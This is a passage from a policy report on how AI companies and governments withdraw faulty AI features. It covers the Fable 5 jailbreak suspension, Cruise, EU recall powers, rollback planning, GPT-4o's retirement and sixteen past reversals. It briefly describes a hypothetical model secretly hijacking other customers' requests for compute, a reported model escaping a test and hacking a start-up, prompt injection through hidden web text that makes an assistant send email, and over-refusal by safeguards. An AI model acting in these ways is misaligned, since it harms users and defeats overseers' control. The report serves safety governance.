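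Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, but about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter. The tests show that weaker models could produce what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. They don't show what somebody else might get out of it with the same technique, which was the government's concern. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities specific to Mythos, but administration officials told Fox Business that it exposed all of them. The government has not published tests to support the officials' claim.

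On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day.

### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that it also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, but did not give a rate.

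Fable 5's safeguards were already strict. As a margin of safety, they block many security tasks that Anthropic considers low-risk. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, but only 17.6% of those that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. These figures cover all the safeguards, so they do not isolate the effect of the new classifier, and the diverted tasks may have been harder. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that after the model's return, some users complained of blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding.

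By Lutnick's account, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. He could reimpose the controls if it failed to do so (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In its own announcement, the company promised government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common standard for the industry.

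### Was the order justified?

Officials had good reasons not to wait for Anthropic's consent. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was judging a flaw in its own safeguards. If the jailbreak did unlock Mythos 5's abilities, a few days' delay could have helped someone attack a power grid. When a missed danger would be far worse than a needless pause, pausing makes sense even if the alarm is probably false. The suspension also led to a fix and closer cooperation in under three weeks.

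However, that reasoning includes only the harm that a pause prevents. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, which remained available, suspending Fable 5 prevented very little harm. The suspension mostly hurt people who had no part in the dispute. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes a British member of parliament who complained that researchers, companies and hospitals in Britain had lost a model they were studying or testing. The security experts made the same complaint in their letter on behalf of people who defend networks.

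The order was also a poor fit for the danger. It restricted users by nationality, so even if Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. A restriction on particular tasks would have addressed the problem more directly, and the two sides ended up with one. Anthropic might have been able to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 on the first night, but that would not have satisfied the order because foreigners would still have had access.

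Neither side could point to a written rule on which jailbreaks justify a withdrawal. Sacks's demand for a fix was unclear because, as former OpenAI board member Helen Toner noted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), researchers widely agree that nobody can eliminate jailbreaks. There was also no rule for ending the suspension. When officials lifted the controls, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes had persuaded them.

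The lack of rules made it easy to suspect the government of other motives. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Sacks denied any connection. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Published criteria would have protected the government from this suspicion and Anthropic from arbitrary treatment.

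The legal basis was doubtful too. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to restrict an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that people who send a prompt and receive an answer never get the model itself, and that the export rules have traditionally left out cloud computing for a similar reason. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in only some countries, yet the order covered all foreigners. The order was challenged in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

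On the public evidence, a restriction of a few days was defensible, but a worldwide suspension of more than two weeks probably wasn't. An emergency order could itself expire by default, perhaps after seven days, unless officials give the company their evidence and state what would end the restriction.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a standing process in which government testers would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and grade its severity on a scale much like Anthropic's own. The response would then range from a patch, to identity checks on users, to cutting off public access. The comparison with other models is the most useful step, because it would have tested Anthropic's main objection within days.

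Congress has considered a broader power. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). A Democrat and a Republican introduced the bill in the House in July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked a start-up (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)).

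### Driverless cars in California

A permit avoids much of the legal argument over a withdrawal, because the company accepts when it applies that the permit can be withdrawn. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them commercially.

In August 2023 a California agency other than the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed the robotaxi company Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit. It thought either step too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet instead, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April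 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked to a stop, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath and dragged them about 20 feet. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), Cruise met with officials the following day and showed them a video that ended at the first stop, without mentioning that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained at the time that it had shown the whole recording.

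On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, including unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing within 60 days, but the suspension would continue in the meantime.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Cruise |
| --- | --- | --- |
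| Time before the order | Three days after release | 22 days after the accident, 11 after the full video arrived |
| Source of the power | Export law, never before applied to an AI model | A condition of the permit |
| Published explanation | None at the time of the order | Four legal grounds and an account of the accident |
| What could continue | Older models | Testing with a safety driver |
| Way back | Licences, or a new decision by the Commerce Secretary | Correct the faults to the DMV's satisfaction |
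| Outcome | Restored within three weeks | Never regained its driverless permits |

The DMV handled the case much better than the Commerce Department later handled Anthropic's, but it was slower and depended on Cruise for the crucial evidence. It also had no proportionate response available when the first problems appeared in August. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV had only ever taken action against two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. A regulator whose only sanction can destroy a business will probably hesitate to use it until somebody gets hurt.

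California changed its rules in April 2026 so that the DMV can cut a company's fleet, limit its cars to certain places, hours, speeds or weather, or require a safety driver. To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing that it has fixed the fault. Companies with deployment permits must now also report crashes and stalled cars. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that police have been able to issue notices for traffic violations since July. The DMV therefore relies somewhat less on what a company chooses to reveal.

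Companies must also complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy lorries, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious accident rule out only serious-accident rates above about one in 17,000 miles, little more than a typical American drives in a year. The testing can screen out bad systems, but the public's protection depends mainly on the DMV's power to restrict a service already running.

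Requiring a permit for every AI feature would be excessive, since most of them don't pose the physical danger that a vehicle does. An AI company can still copy the graded restrictions and the published order.

### The EU's power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act explicitly empowers the European Commission to remove general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission has been able to enforce this part of the Act since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although this is formally a request, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

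The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as stopping further supply, and recall as also disabling the system for those who already have it. The difference hardly matters for a model that runs on the company's own servers, and a complete recall of downloaded weights would be impossible.

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. A scientific panel can alert it to a suspected risk. The Commission may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole EU market, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

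This process is fairer than a letter that takes effect on a Friday evening, but probably slower. The Act's test for a recall is also vague, requiring only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model yet. It would probably not use the power against the invented browser assistant for buying the wrong flights, because that is a fault in one product and not a systemic risk from a model.

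### Why a promise to withdraw is hard to believe

For most features, then, no outside authority will act, and users have to rely on the company's promise. Such a promise is easy to make before the launch, when there are no customers to upset, but the company may later find that breaking it costs less than keeping it.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977 with the example of a flood plain. A government says it will never build flood defences there, because it does not want people to live on the plain. But people expect the government to protect them once there are enough houses, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the defences. Firms that build on an AI feature can reason in the same way. The more of them depend on it, the less likely the company is to withdraw it, whatever it said at the launch.

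Suppose the company with the browser assistant would lose $30 million by ending purchases without approval. If it keeps the faulty feature, it will lose $10 million in refunds and departing customers, while other people bear the rest of the harm. It saves $20 million by breaking its promise. If q is the probability that the breach comes to light and B is what the company then loses, it has a financial reason to keep the promise only if

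q × B > $20 million

B has to exceed $80 million if the chance of discovery, q, is one in four, but only $25 million if it is 80%. Anything that binds the company has to raise q or B, or make the faulty feature more expensive to keep. Some managers may keep a promise because they think they should, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones.

### Testing four ways to bind a company

**Publishing the promise** raises q and B, as it may have done for Amylyx. It works less well if few customers care about the harm, or if the company can rewrite the promise first, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. In the United States, a published promise may have legal force, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. The FTC could more easily pursue a company that wrote "we will restrict the feature within four hours" than one that promised to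 take safety seriously.

Contracts can set B directly, but customers who rely on a feature usually want a promise that it will stay, and the stranger whose email the assistant leaks has no contract. A company could instead deposit money with a third party, which would give it to charity if the company missed a withdrawal deadline. Or an insurer could refuse to cover harm after that deadline, which would make a faulty feature more expensive to keep. Both arrangements need somebody independent to decide whether the criterion was met, and a large deposit would give the company a strong reason to argue that it wasn't.

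An unusually strong sanction backs Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department. In June Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the controls if circumstances changed (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)), and he kept a similar power when he lifted them. For a company about to sell shares, the threat of another suspension matters far more than $80 million. But these commitments cover testing and information, not withdrawal, and one official decides whether Anthropic has met them.

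**California's SB 53** makes some published promises enforceable. Since January 2026, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the browser example, that penalty would not outweigh a saving of $20 million, even if the violation were certain to be discovered. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, about a million times the maximum penalty for a violation.

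The law doesn't require a framework to include any rule for withdrawing a model, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so unwanted purchases are far too small to count. Its protection for employees who report dangers may be more useful than its fines, because employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored its own rules.

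**Evaluators working inside a company** mainly raise q, the chance of discovery. They can read internal reports, talk to staff and see which complaints the product team has dismissed. Rein and Kaufman could hardly have found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring by using ChatGPT as ordinary users. In the example, an evaluator who raised q from 25% to 80% would cut the penalty needed from $80 million to $25 million.

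However, access may achieve little without the power to act on what it reveals. US bank examiners work closely with the banks they supervise and can see their confidential records. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve concluded that its staff had seen many of the problems but not done enough to make the bank fix them. An AI evaluator without legal authority would be in a weaker position, and might soften a report to avoid losing access.

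The contract can reduce that danger. It should run until after the trial's final decision, with the fee paid in advance, so that the company gains nothing by ending it early. The evaluator should choose which records to examine and publish its conclusions without the company's approval, apart from narrow redactions for security. The evaluator should also be able to impose a mild restriction on its own.

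### Who can stop the browser assistant

The company could divide the reversal right for its 60-day trial as follows:

| Holder | What they can do |
| --- | --- |
| Any engineer or safety specialist on duty | Make the assistant ask before every purchase, at any time |
| Outside evaluator | Do the same, see all reports including rejected ones, and publish its findings |
| Head of safety, or a named deputy | Decide within three days whether to lift the restriction or go further |
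| Chief executive | Overrule the head of safety, but only in a signed public statement with reasons |
| Board | Remove the head of safety during the trial, which nobody else may do |

The list includes the chief executive because a rule that ignored their influence would probably fail the first time it was needed. A public statement makes it harder to overrule the head of safety and lets the evaluator reply. Staff who impose a restriction in good faith should face no penalty if it turns out to be unnecessary, since requiring approval for a few hours does little harm.

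The company could also deposit $25 million for the length of the trial and forfeit it if the evaluator finds that the company missed a withdrawal deadline. Regulators would keep their legal powers. The company should send them the complete record of any serious incident the same day, so that they don't have to get part of it from another agency, as the DMV did with Cruise.

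## Carrying out a withdrawal

Once somebody with a reversal right orders a withdrawal, engineers and support staff carry it out. They confirm the reported problem, limit the damage with a quick partial measure, and switch the feature off or restore an earlier version. They move users to a fallback, deal with unfinished tasks and stored data, and tell everyone affected. Then they find out what went wrong and decide whether the feature may return. The order can vary, since an automatic restriction can take effect before anybody has confirmed the problem.

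### Feature flags, canaries and rollbacks

A feature flag is a setting that turns a function on or off without new software. The program checks the setting whenever it reaches the function, so an engineer can change one value on the company's servers and, within minutes, stop the invented browser assistant from buying things. A flag can also apply to only some users, so a company can release a feature to 1% of them. The assistant needs separate flags for memory, each tool and purchases without approval. With a single flag, staff would have to choose between leaving a dangerous function on and turning everything off, and they would probably hesitate.

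A canary release gives a new version to a small group first and compares that group with the rest. It resembles a trial release but is usually much shorter, often lasting hours, and it mainly detects faults that software can count, such as crashes and delays. It would catch an assistant that freezes on payment pages, but probably not one that leaks somebody's address twice a week.

A rollback returns the whole service to an earlier version. *Statement 36*, part of an Australian government standard for AI systems, recommends automatic rollback after critical failures an agency has defined in advance, and a human decision after any other failure. It also recommends checking that a system works before sending users to it, and protecting data during the change.

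A rollback that nobody has rehearsed can make matters worse. In late July 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. The software reused an old flag that, on the eighth server, still switched on a trading function Knight had abandoned years before. When the software went live on 1 August, the eighth server began sending faulty orders. Staff responded by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which then began to run the old function too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

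Staff can rehearse a withdrawal by switching the feature off for a small random group of users on an ordinary day, timing each step and checking that the feature has stopped. They should rehearse at least once at night, with the deputies in charge.

### Why AI is harder to roll back

Restoring last week's code usually restores an ordinary program's behaviour, but an assistant's behaviour depends on the model's weights, the instructions it receives before each session, the filters that check its output, its tools, and what it has stored about each user. Restoring only the weights could pair an old model with instructions written for a new one. The company should save the weights, instructions, filters and tool settings together as one version, and test that version before it has to restore it. It can't treat the assistant's memory of users the same way, because restoring last week's copy would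 erase what they have told the assistant since then, and that copy might still contain a false detail that an attacker planted earlier.

The older version may also be less safe. Anthropic's browser extension, for example, was much easier to attack when it used the model and safeguards of November 2025 than when it used those of 2026. A company that went back to such a combination because of an unrelated fault would expose its users to attack again.

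O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that secretly hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power for itself. The 3% rule for unsatisfactory answers cuts off most customers automatically, but essential users keep access and go on getting corrupted answers. By five in the morning the night team has concluded that there has been a hack, but it doesn't know the cause. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down, as the plan allows. The team later discovers that the model itself was responsible. The developer won't bring back an earlier model without first testing whether it would do the same. Keeping the service on for essential users left the faulty model with the customers it could harm most, who needed a different system to fall back on.

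Related products can also share a fault. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that ChatGPT's voice and image functions used base models similar to GPT-4o's and stayed in service when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. This was harmless because the retirement was routine, but if OpenAI had removed GPT-4o because of a training fault, it would have had to check those models too.

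### Fallbacks and business customers

A fallback has to do enough of the job, be safe and handle the extra users. For the browser assistant, the simplest fallback is the same assistant requiring approval for purchases, because nearly everything else stays the same. Moving people to a different model is riskier. If that model normally handles 5% of sessions, taking over all of them will suddenly increase its load to 20 times the usual level. Engineers therefore prefer to shift users gradually, but this leaves some of them with the faulty feature for longer. In an emergency, it is better to switch off the dangerous function for everyone at once and let some users wait for the fallback.

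O'Brien and colleagues suggest ordinary software or human operators as fallbacks for customers who cannot do without the service. They also warn that in some fields, such as the control of nuclear weapons, limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

Business customers usually need longer than individuals to adapt to a withdrawal because they have to rewrite and retest their own products. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it moved people's existing conversations to newer models but let organisations keep GPT-4o for seven more weeks inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar transition period for customers whose work relies on an older model. Such an extension suits a planned retirement, but if the model were dangerous, it would prolong the danger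 where people use the model most heavily.

The fallback should also last. OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Anyone who had settled on GPT-5.1 as a substitute had to switch models again.

Contracts can make a withdrawal harder than it needs to be. If a company guarantees that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, it owes customers money for every hour a faulty feature is off, which gives it a reason to restore the feature too soon. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for serious incidents, and refunds whose cost the company has estimated before release. They also recommend that the developer warn safety-critical customers first, then other businesses. For individual subscribers, an email and a public announcement may be enough.

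### What users lose

Replika is an app in which people create an AI friend or partner. In February 2023, under pressure from regulators, its maker removed erotic role-play without announcing the change. Users still had their companions, but many felt that the companions had become somebody else. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises a case study which found that users described the change as the companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. Julian De Freitas and colleagues also found mourning and worse mental health among users. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

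Erotic role-play is an unusual feature, so other changes may have different effects. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company altered or ended an AI companion that people were already using. Safety or legal compliance was a reason in 15 of them. Companies gave adequate warning in only ten cases and practical help, such as a way to export conversations, in only eight. In five cases, the company restricted what people could say to the companion or get from it, each time for safety or compliance and without adequate warning.

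For 19 of the 30 cases, the researchers analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Software classified the posts for signs of distress. The statistical model allowed for earlier trends and for changes in three other communities, which discuss films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a change, and the language of grief became more intense. Several of these reactions were worse when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, or when the company offered no practical help.

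The study probably overstates the effect of a typical change. Except where a companion disappeared completely, Do and colleagues included only cases with a documented negative reaction. Distressed people may also have posted more than usual while contented users stayed away, so the results describe the communities, not the health of individual users. But an increase in suicidal expression is serious enough that a company should prepare for it before the evidence improves.

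OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice, which gives a rare chance to compare withdrawals of the same model. It first removed the model from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but users protested and it restored the model within days.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Hardly any | 15 days |
| Replacement | GPT-5, released the same day | Mainly GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and tone |
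| Extra time | None at first | Seven weeks for organisations' custom GPTs |
| Protest | Thousands of posts within hours | The busiest period of the whole campaign |
| Outcome | Restored within days as an older option | Not restored to ChatGPT |

Lai studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user regretted not getting a chance to say goodbye. Among the 31 posts that most strongly described the change as forced on users, 52% also spoke of rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Taking away people's choice may therefore have turned private disappointment into a campaign, although 31 posts is a very small group and the whole sample came from only 381 accounts.

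Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% asked for GPT-4o to stay or return, about 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement, and only 1% asked for compensation or similar remedies. These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only how reliably it sorts users' reasons, using 200 posts.

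Neither study shows how ChatGPT's users felt in general, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag. OpenAI reported in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes people on free plans, it understates the model's popularity, since OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On a service with more than 500 million weekly users, 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

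### Attachment and warning

Users' attachment makes a withdrawal harder on them, and the company should count this along with everything else they lose, but should not give them a veto. If a feature is harming people, waiting prolongs the harm and lets users grow more attached. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern. The warning is plausible, but a company could use it to dismiss any complaint. In Wu's sample, 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o made the ordinary customer complaint that nothing equivalent had replaced it.

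Attachment is a better argument for acting early. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) asks when it becomes too late to control such a model as more people grow attached to it, much as Collingridge asked about technologies generally. A 12-week study of 25 Replika users, which Wu cites, found that relationships with the chatbot generally formed gradually. A trial of two or three weeks would therefore spare people some of the loss, but it would also miss harms that develop slowly. The shorter trial is probably right for a companion app, followed by a few months of contact with the same users to see how they cope without it. The browser assistant can keep its 60-day trial because fewer people will become attached to a tool for tasks like booking flights, although its memory might make it feel more personal.

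Warning people seems to help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they knew that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end, especially if they were strongly attached. But a warning doesn't remove the grief. The companion app Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead, and many of the 58 users in one study still described it as a death. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before withdrawing GPT-4o in 2026, and users still protested. It did not reverse its decision that time, but the notice may have had little to do with that, because its newer models had improved and most users had already switched to them.

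A company can tell people on the first day of a trial, in the product itself, that the feature may be withdrawn and what they would have instead, since an urgent fault leaves no time for two weeks' notice. If such a fault appears, the company can remove the dangerous function and leave the harmless ones, so that people can still read old conversations and save what matters to them.

The company can also find out beforehand what users would miss. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a study that asked frequent users in South Korea to do without language models for four working days and to fill in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Ten people completed the study properly. A similar exercise with volunteers halfway through a trial would show where the fallback is inadequate.

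### The plan for the browser assistant

Suppose a user reports that text hidden in a web page made the assistant send an email. One credible report meets the criterion for tool use, and the company then has an hour to restrict the feature.

| Time after the report | Action | Responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | Check the session log, and treat the report as credible if the log doesn't settle the matter | Engineer on duty |
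| 30 minutes | Switch off sending, deleting, submitting and buying, and stop using stored memories | Engineer on duty |
| 1 hour | Confirm on test accounts that these functions are off, pause unfinished tasks and display a notice in the assistant | Engineer on duty |
| 2 hours | Contact people with half-finished purchases and businesses that rely on the assistant | Support staff |
| Same day | Send the full record to the outside evaluator and regulators, and email all trial users | Head of safety |
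| 3 days | Lift the restriction, keep it or end the trial | Head of safety |
| 14 days | Publish the cause and explain why earlier tests missed it | Reviewer outside the product team |

The plan also stops the assistant from using memory, which the criterion doesn't require, because the page that caused the email may have planted a false detail there too. Users can still read web pages with the assistant and have it write drafts. If switching off these functions doesn't stop the fault, the company restores the last complete version it has tested. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after first reducing the harm with a quick change to the model's instructions.

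**Half-finished tasks** need rules that staff can apply quickly. If the assistant has only read pages, the company cancels the task and tells the user. If it has filled in a form without submitting it, the company saves the form as a draft. If it has submitted an order but received no confirmation, nobody should try again before checking with the seller, because a second attempt might buy the same thing twice. The worst cases are partly complete tasks, such as booking an outbound flight without a return. In these cases, a staff member asks the user whether to finish the booking or cancel it, and the company pays any extra cost.

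Whether support staff can call everyone who is in the middle of a purchase depends on the size of the trial. If sessions last six minutes on average, about 420 of the day's 100,000 are in progress at any moment. If 2% of those are in the middle of a purchase, staff have about eight people to call. At full release they would have more than 800, so the company would need software to sort the cases before expanding the trial.

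**Remembered data** should first be frozen, so that the assistant can neither read it nor add to it and only the investigators can access a copy. Each stored detail should carry a record of the session and web page it came from, so that the company can find everything that entered memory from the malicious page, show it to the affected users and remove it. Without that record, the company would have to either delete everyone's memories or restore the planted ones along with the rest.

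If the company ends the trial, it deletes the stored details after 30 days, as it would at expiry. It also needs to delete any copies in search indexes, activity logs and the systems of partner firms, and should set backups to expire within a further 30 days. It can test the deletion by storing distinctive invented details in dummy accounts at the start of the trial and searching every system for them at the end. It should not train any model on remembered details, because it would be very hard to prove afterwards that the weights no longer contained them. If a user asks for immediate deletion during an investigation, the company deletes the personal details and keeps only the malicious text and a record of what the assistant did.

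**Return** should have conditions too. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because subscribers asked for it. That was reasonable because OpenAI had dropped the model as outdated, although Wu notes that the company considered GPT-5 better at reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. Popularity should not count toward restoring a feature that a company withdrew because of a fault. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive tests before a model returns, ideally with outside auditors, and an extremely high bar if the model has shown that it could cause a catastrophe.

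For the browser assistant, engineers must reproduce the fault in the old version and show that the same attack fails in the new one. The outside evaluator then tries 300 newly written attacks of the same type. If none succeeds, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 1%, at least for attacks like those. A tenth of the trial users then get the sending function back a week before the others. That week should show whether the repair has broken something else, though real attacks are too rare for it to show much about them. A second credible report of the same fault ends the trial. So does a suspension of more than ten days, since the confirmatory study would by then have lost too much data.

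### Signs that a plan would fail

Most weaknesses in such a plan are visible before the first user joins:

- Nobody has ever moved real users to the fallback, or the company is about to retire it.
- One flag controls several functions, or an engineer has reused an old one.
- The person on duty needs permission from somebody who may be asleep.
- The last rehearsal took three hours, and the deadline is still one hour.
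- The company has kept the old model's weights but not the instructions and filters that went with them.
- Staff can't say how many tasks are in progress, or where a stored detail came from.
- Business customers would learn about the withdrawal from error messages.
- The feature is to return "once fixed", and nobody has written down who decides that it is.

The company can fix most of these in a few days before the launch, so finding any of them is a good reason to postpone it.

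## Do AI companies withdraw what they release?

A withdrawal plan is useful only if the company carries it out. In the earlier worked example, a trial was worth running only if the company would withdraw a failed feature at least 41% of the time. AI companies don't publish how often they withdraw failed features. The nearest substitute is the public record of features they released and then withdrew.

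### Sixteen reversals

The table lists 16 reversals between January 2023 and early December 2026. A case counts if a company released a feature, or a change to one, to the public and then removed, paused or restricted it because of a fault or an objection. This excludes products that closed for commercial reasons, such as OpenAI's browser Atlas, and models replaced by newer ones. It also excludes Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended because of a government order, and the first version of Recall, which Microsoft pulled before launch. The cases come from company announcements and English-language news, so the table omits any reversals that neither covered.

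| Feature and company | Reversed | Days from release | What prompted it | Full or partial | Published criterion | Came back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erotic role-play, Replika | February 2023 | Years | Regulators | Full | No | Yes, for existing users |
| Long conversations with Bing Chat, Microsoft | February 2023 | 10 | Press reports and the company's own data | Partial | No | Yes, by stages |
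| Web browsing in ChatGPT, OpenAI | July 2023 | About 50 | Unclear | Full | No | Yes |
| Images of people in Gemini, Google | February 2024 | 21 | Users' complaints | Partial | No | Yes |
| "Sky" voice in ChatGPT, OpenAI | May 2024 | About 240 | Complaint by an actor | Full | No | No |
| AI profiles on Instagram and Facebook, Meta | January 2025 | About 460 | Users' complaints | Full | No | No |
| News summaries on the iPhone, Apple | January 2025 | 80 for testers, 91 for everyone | Complaints by news organisations | Partial | No | Yes |
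| GPT-4o update, OpenAI | April 2025 | 4 | Users' complaints and the company's monitoring | Full | No | No |
| Ask Photos, Google | June 2025 | About 270 | A user's complaint and the company's own judgement | Partial | No | Yes |
| Update to Grok's replies on X, xAI | July 2025 | Less than 1 | Users' complaints | Full | No | No |
| Searchable shared chats in ChatGPT, OpenAI | July 2025 | Unknown | Press report | Full | No | No |
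| Open-ended chat for under-18s, Character.AI | November 2025 | More than 3 years | Lawsuits and regulators | Partial | No | No |
| Image editing by Grok on X, xAI | January 2026 | About 16 and 21 | Users, press and governments | Partial | No | Limits stayed |
| AI search of browsing history in Edge, Microsoft | June 2026 | Unknown | Users' complaints | Full | No | Unknown |
| Images based on Instagram accounts, Meta | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | Users' complaints | Full | No | Undecided |
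| "Create image" in Google Earth, Google | July 2026 | 1 | Researchers' complaints | Full | No | Promised |

"No" in the last column means only that no return had become public. "Partial" means the company kept the feature for some users or some purposes.

### Gemini's pictures and Apple's headlines

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard on 1 February 2024 and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. Later that month, users posted pictures in which Gemini had drawn German soldiers of 1943 as Black or Asian and the founders of the United States as a racially mixed group. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from drawing people but left its other image generation available.

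Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran Google's search business, explained the next day that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a few days later that he hoped to restore the feature within weeks. Google restored it after six months, with a newer image model and for paying subscribers first. A tester with a list of fifty historical prompts could have found the main fault in an afternoon, without a public release.

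Apple's fault was harder to predict but took longer to remove. From October 2024, newer iPhones could condense several notifications into one line. In December the BBC complained that a summary of its alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple said nothing in public for more than three weeks, during which another summary named the winner of the world darts championship before the final had been played. Apple then promised a label saying that the summaries came from AI.

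On 16 January 2025 Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software. Everyone else got the change on 27 January, 45 days after the BBC's complaint. The summaries ran on people's phones, so Apple delivered the change through a software update. It kept summaries for other apps, such as messaging, where errors do less harm. News summaries returned that September, but users had to turn them on and saw a warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning.

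The BBC had not asked for the feature and had no contract that covered it, yet the false headlines appeared next to its name. If Apple had counted only complaints from iPhone owners, it would have missed complaints from those with the most reason to object.

### Searchable chats and Grok's image editing

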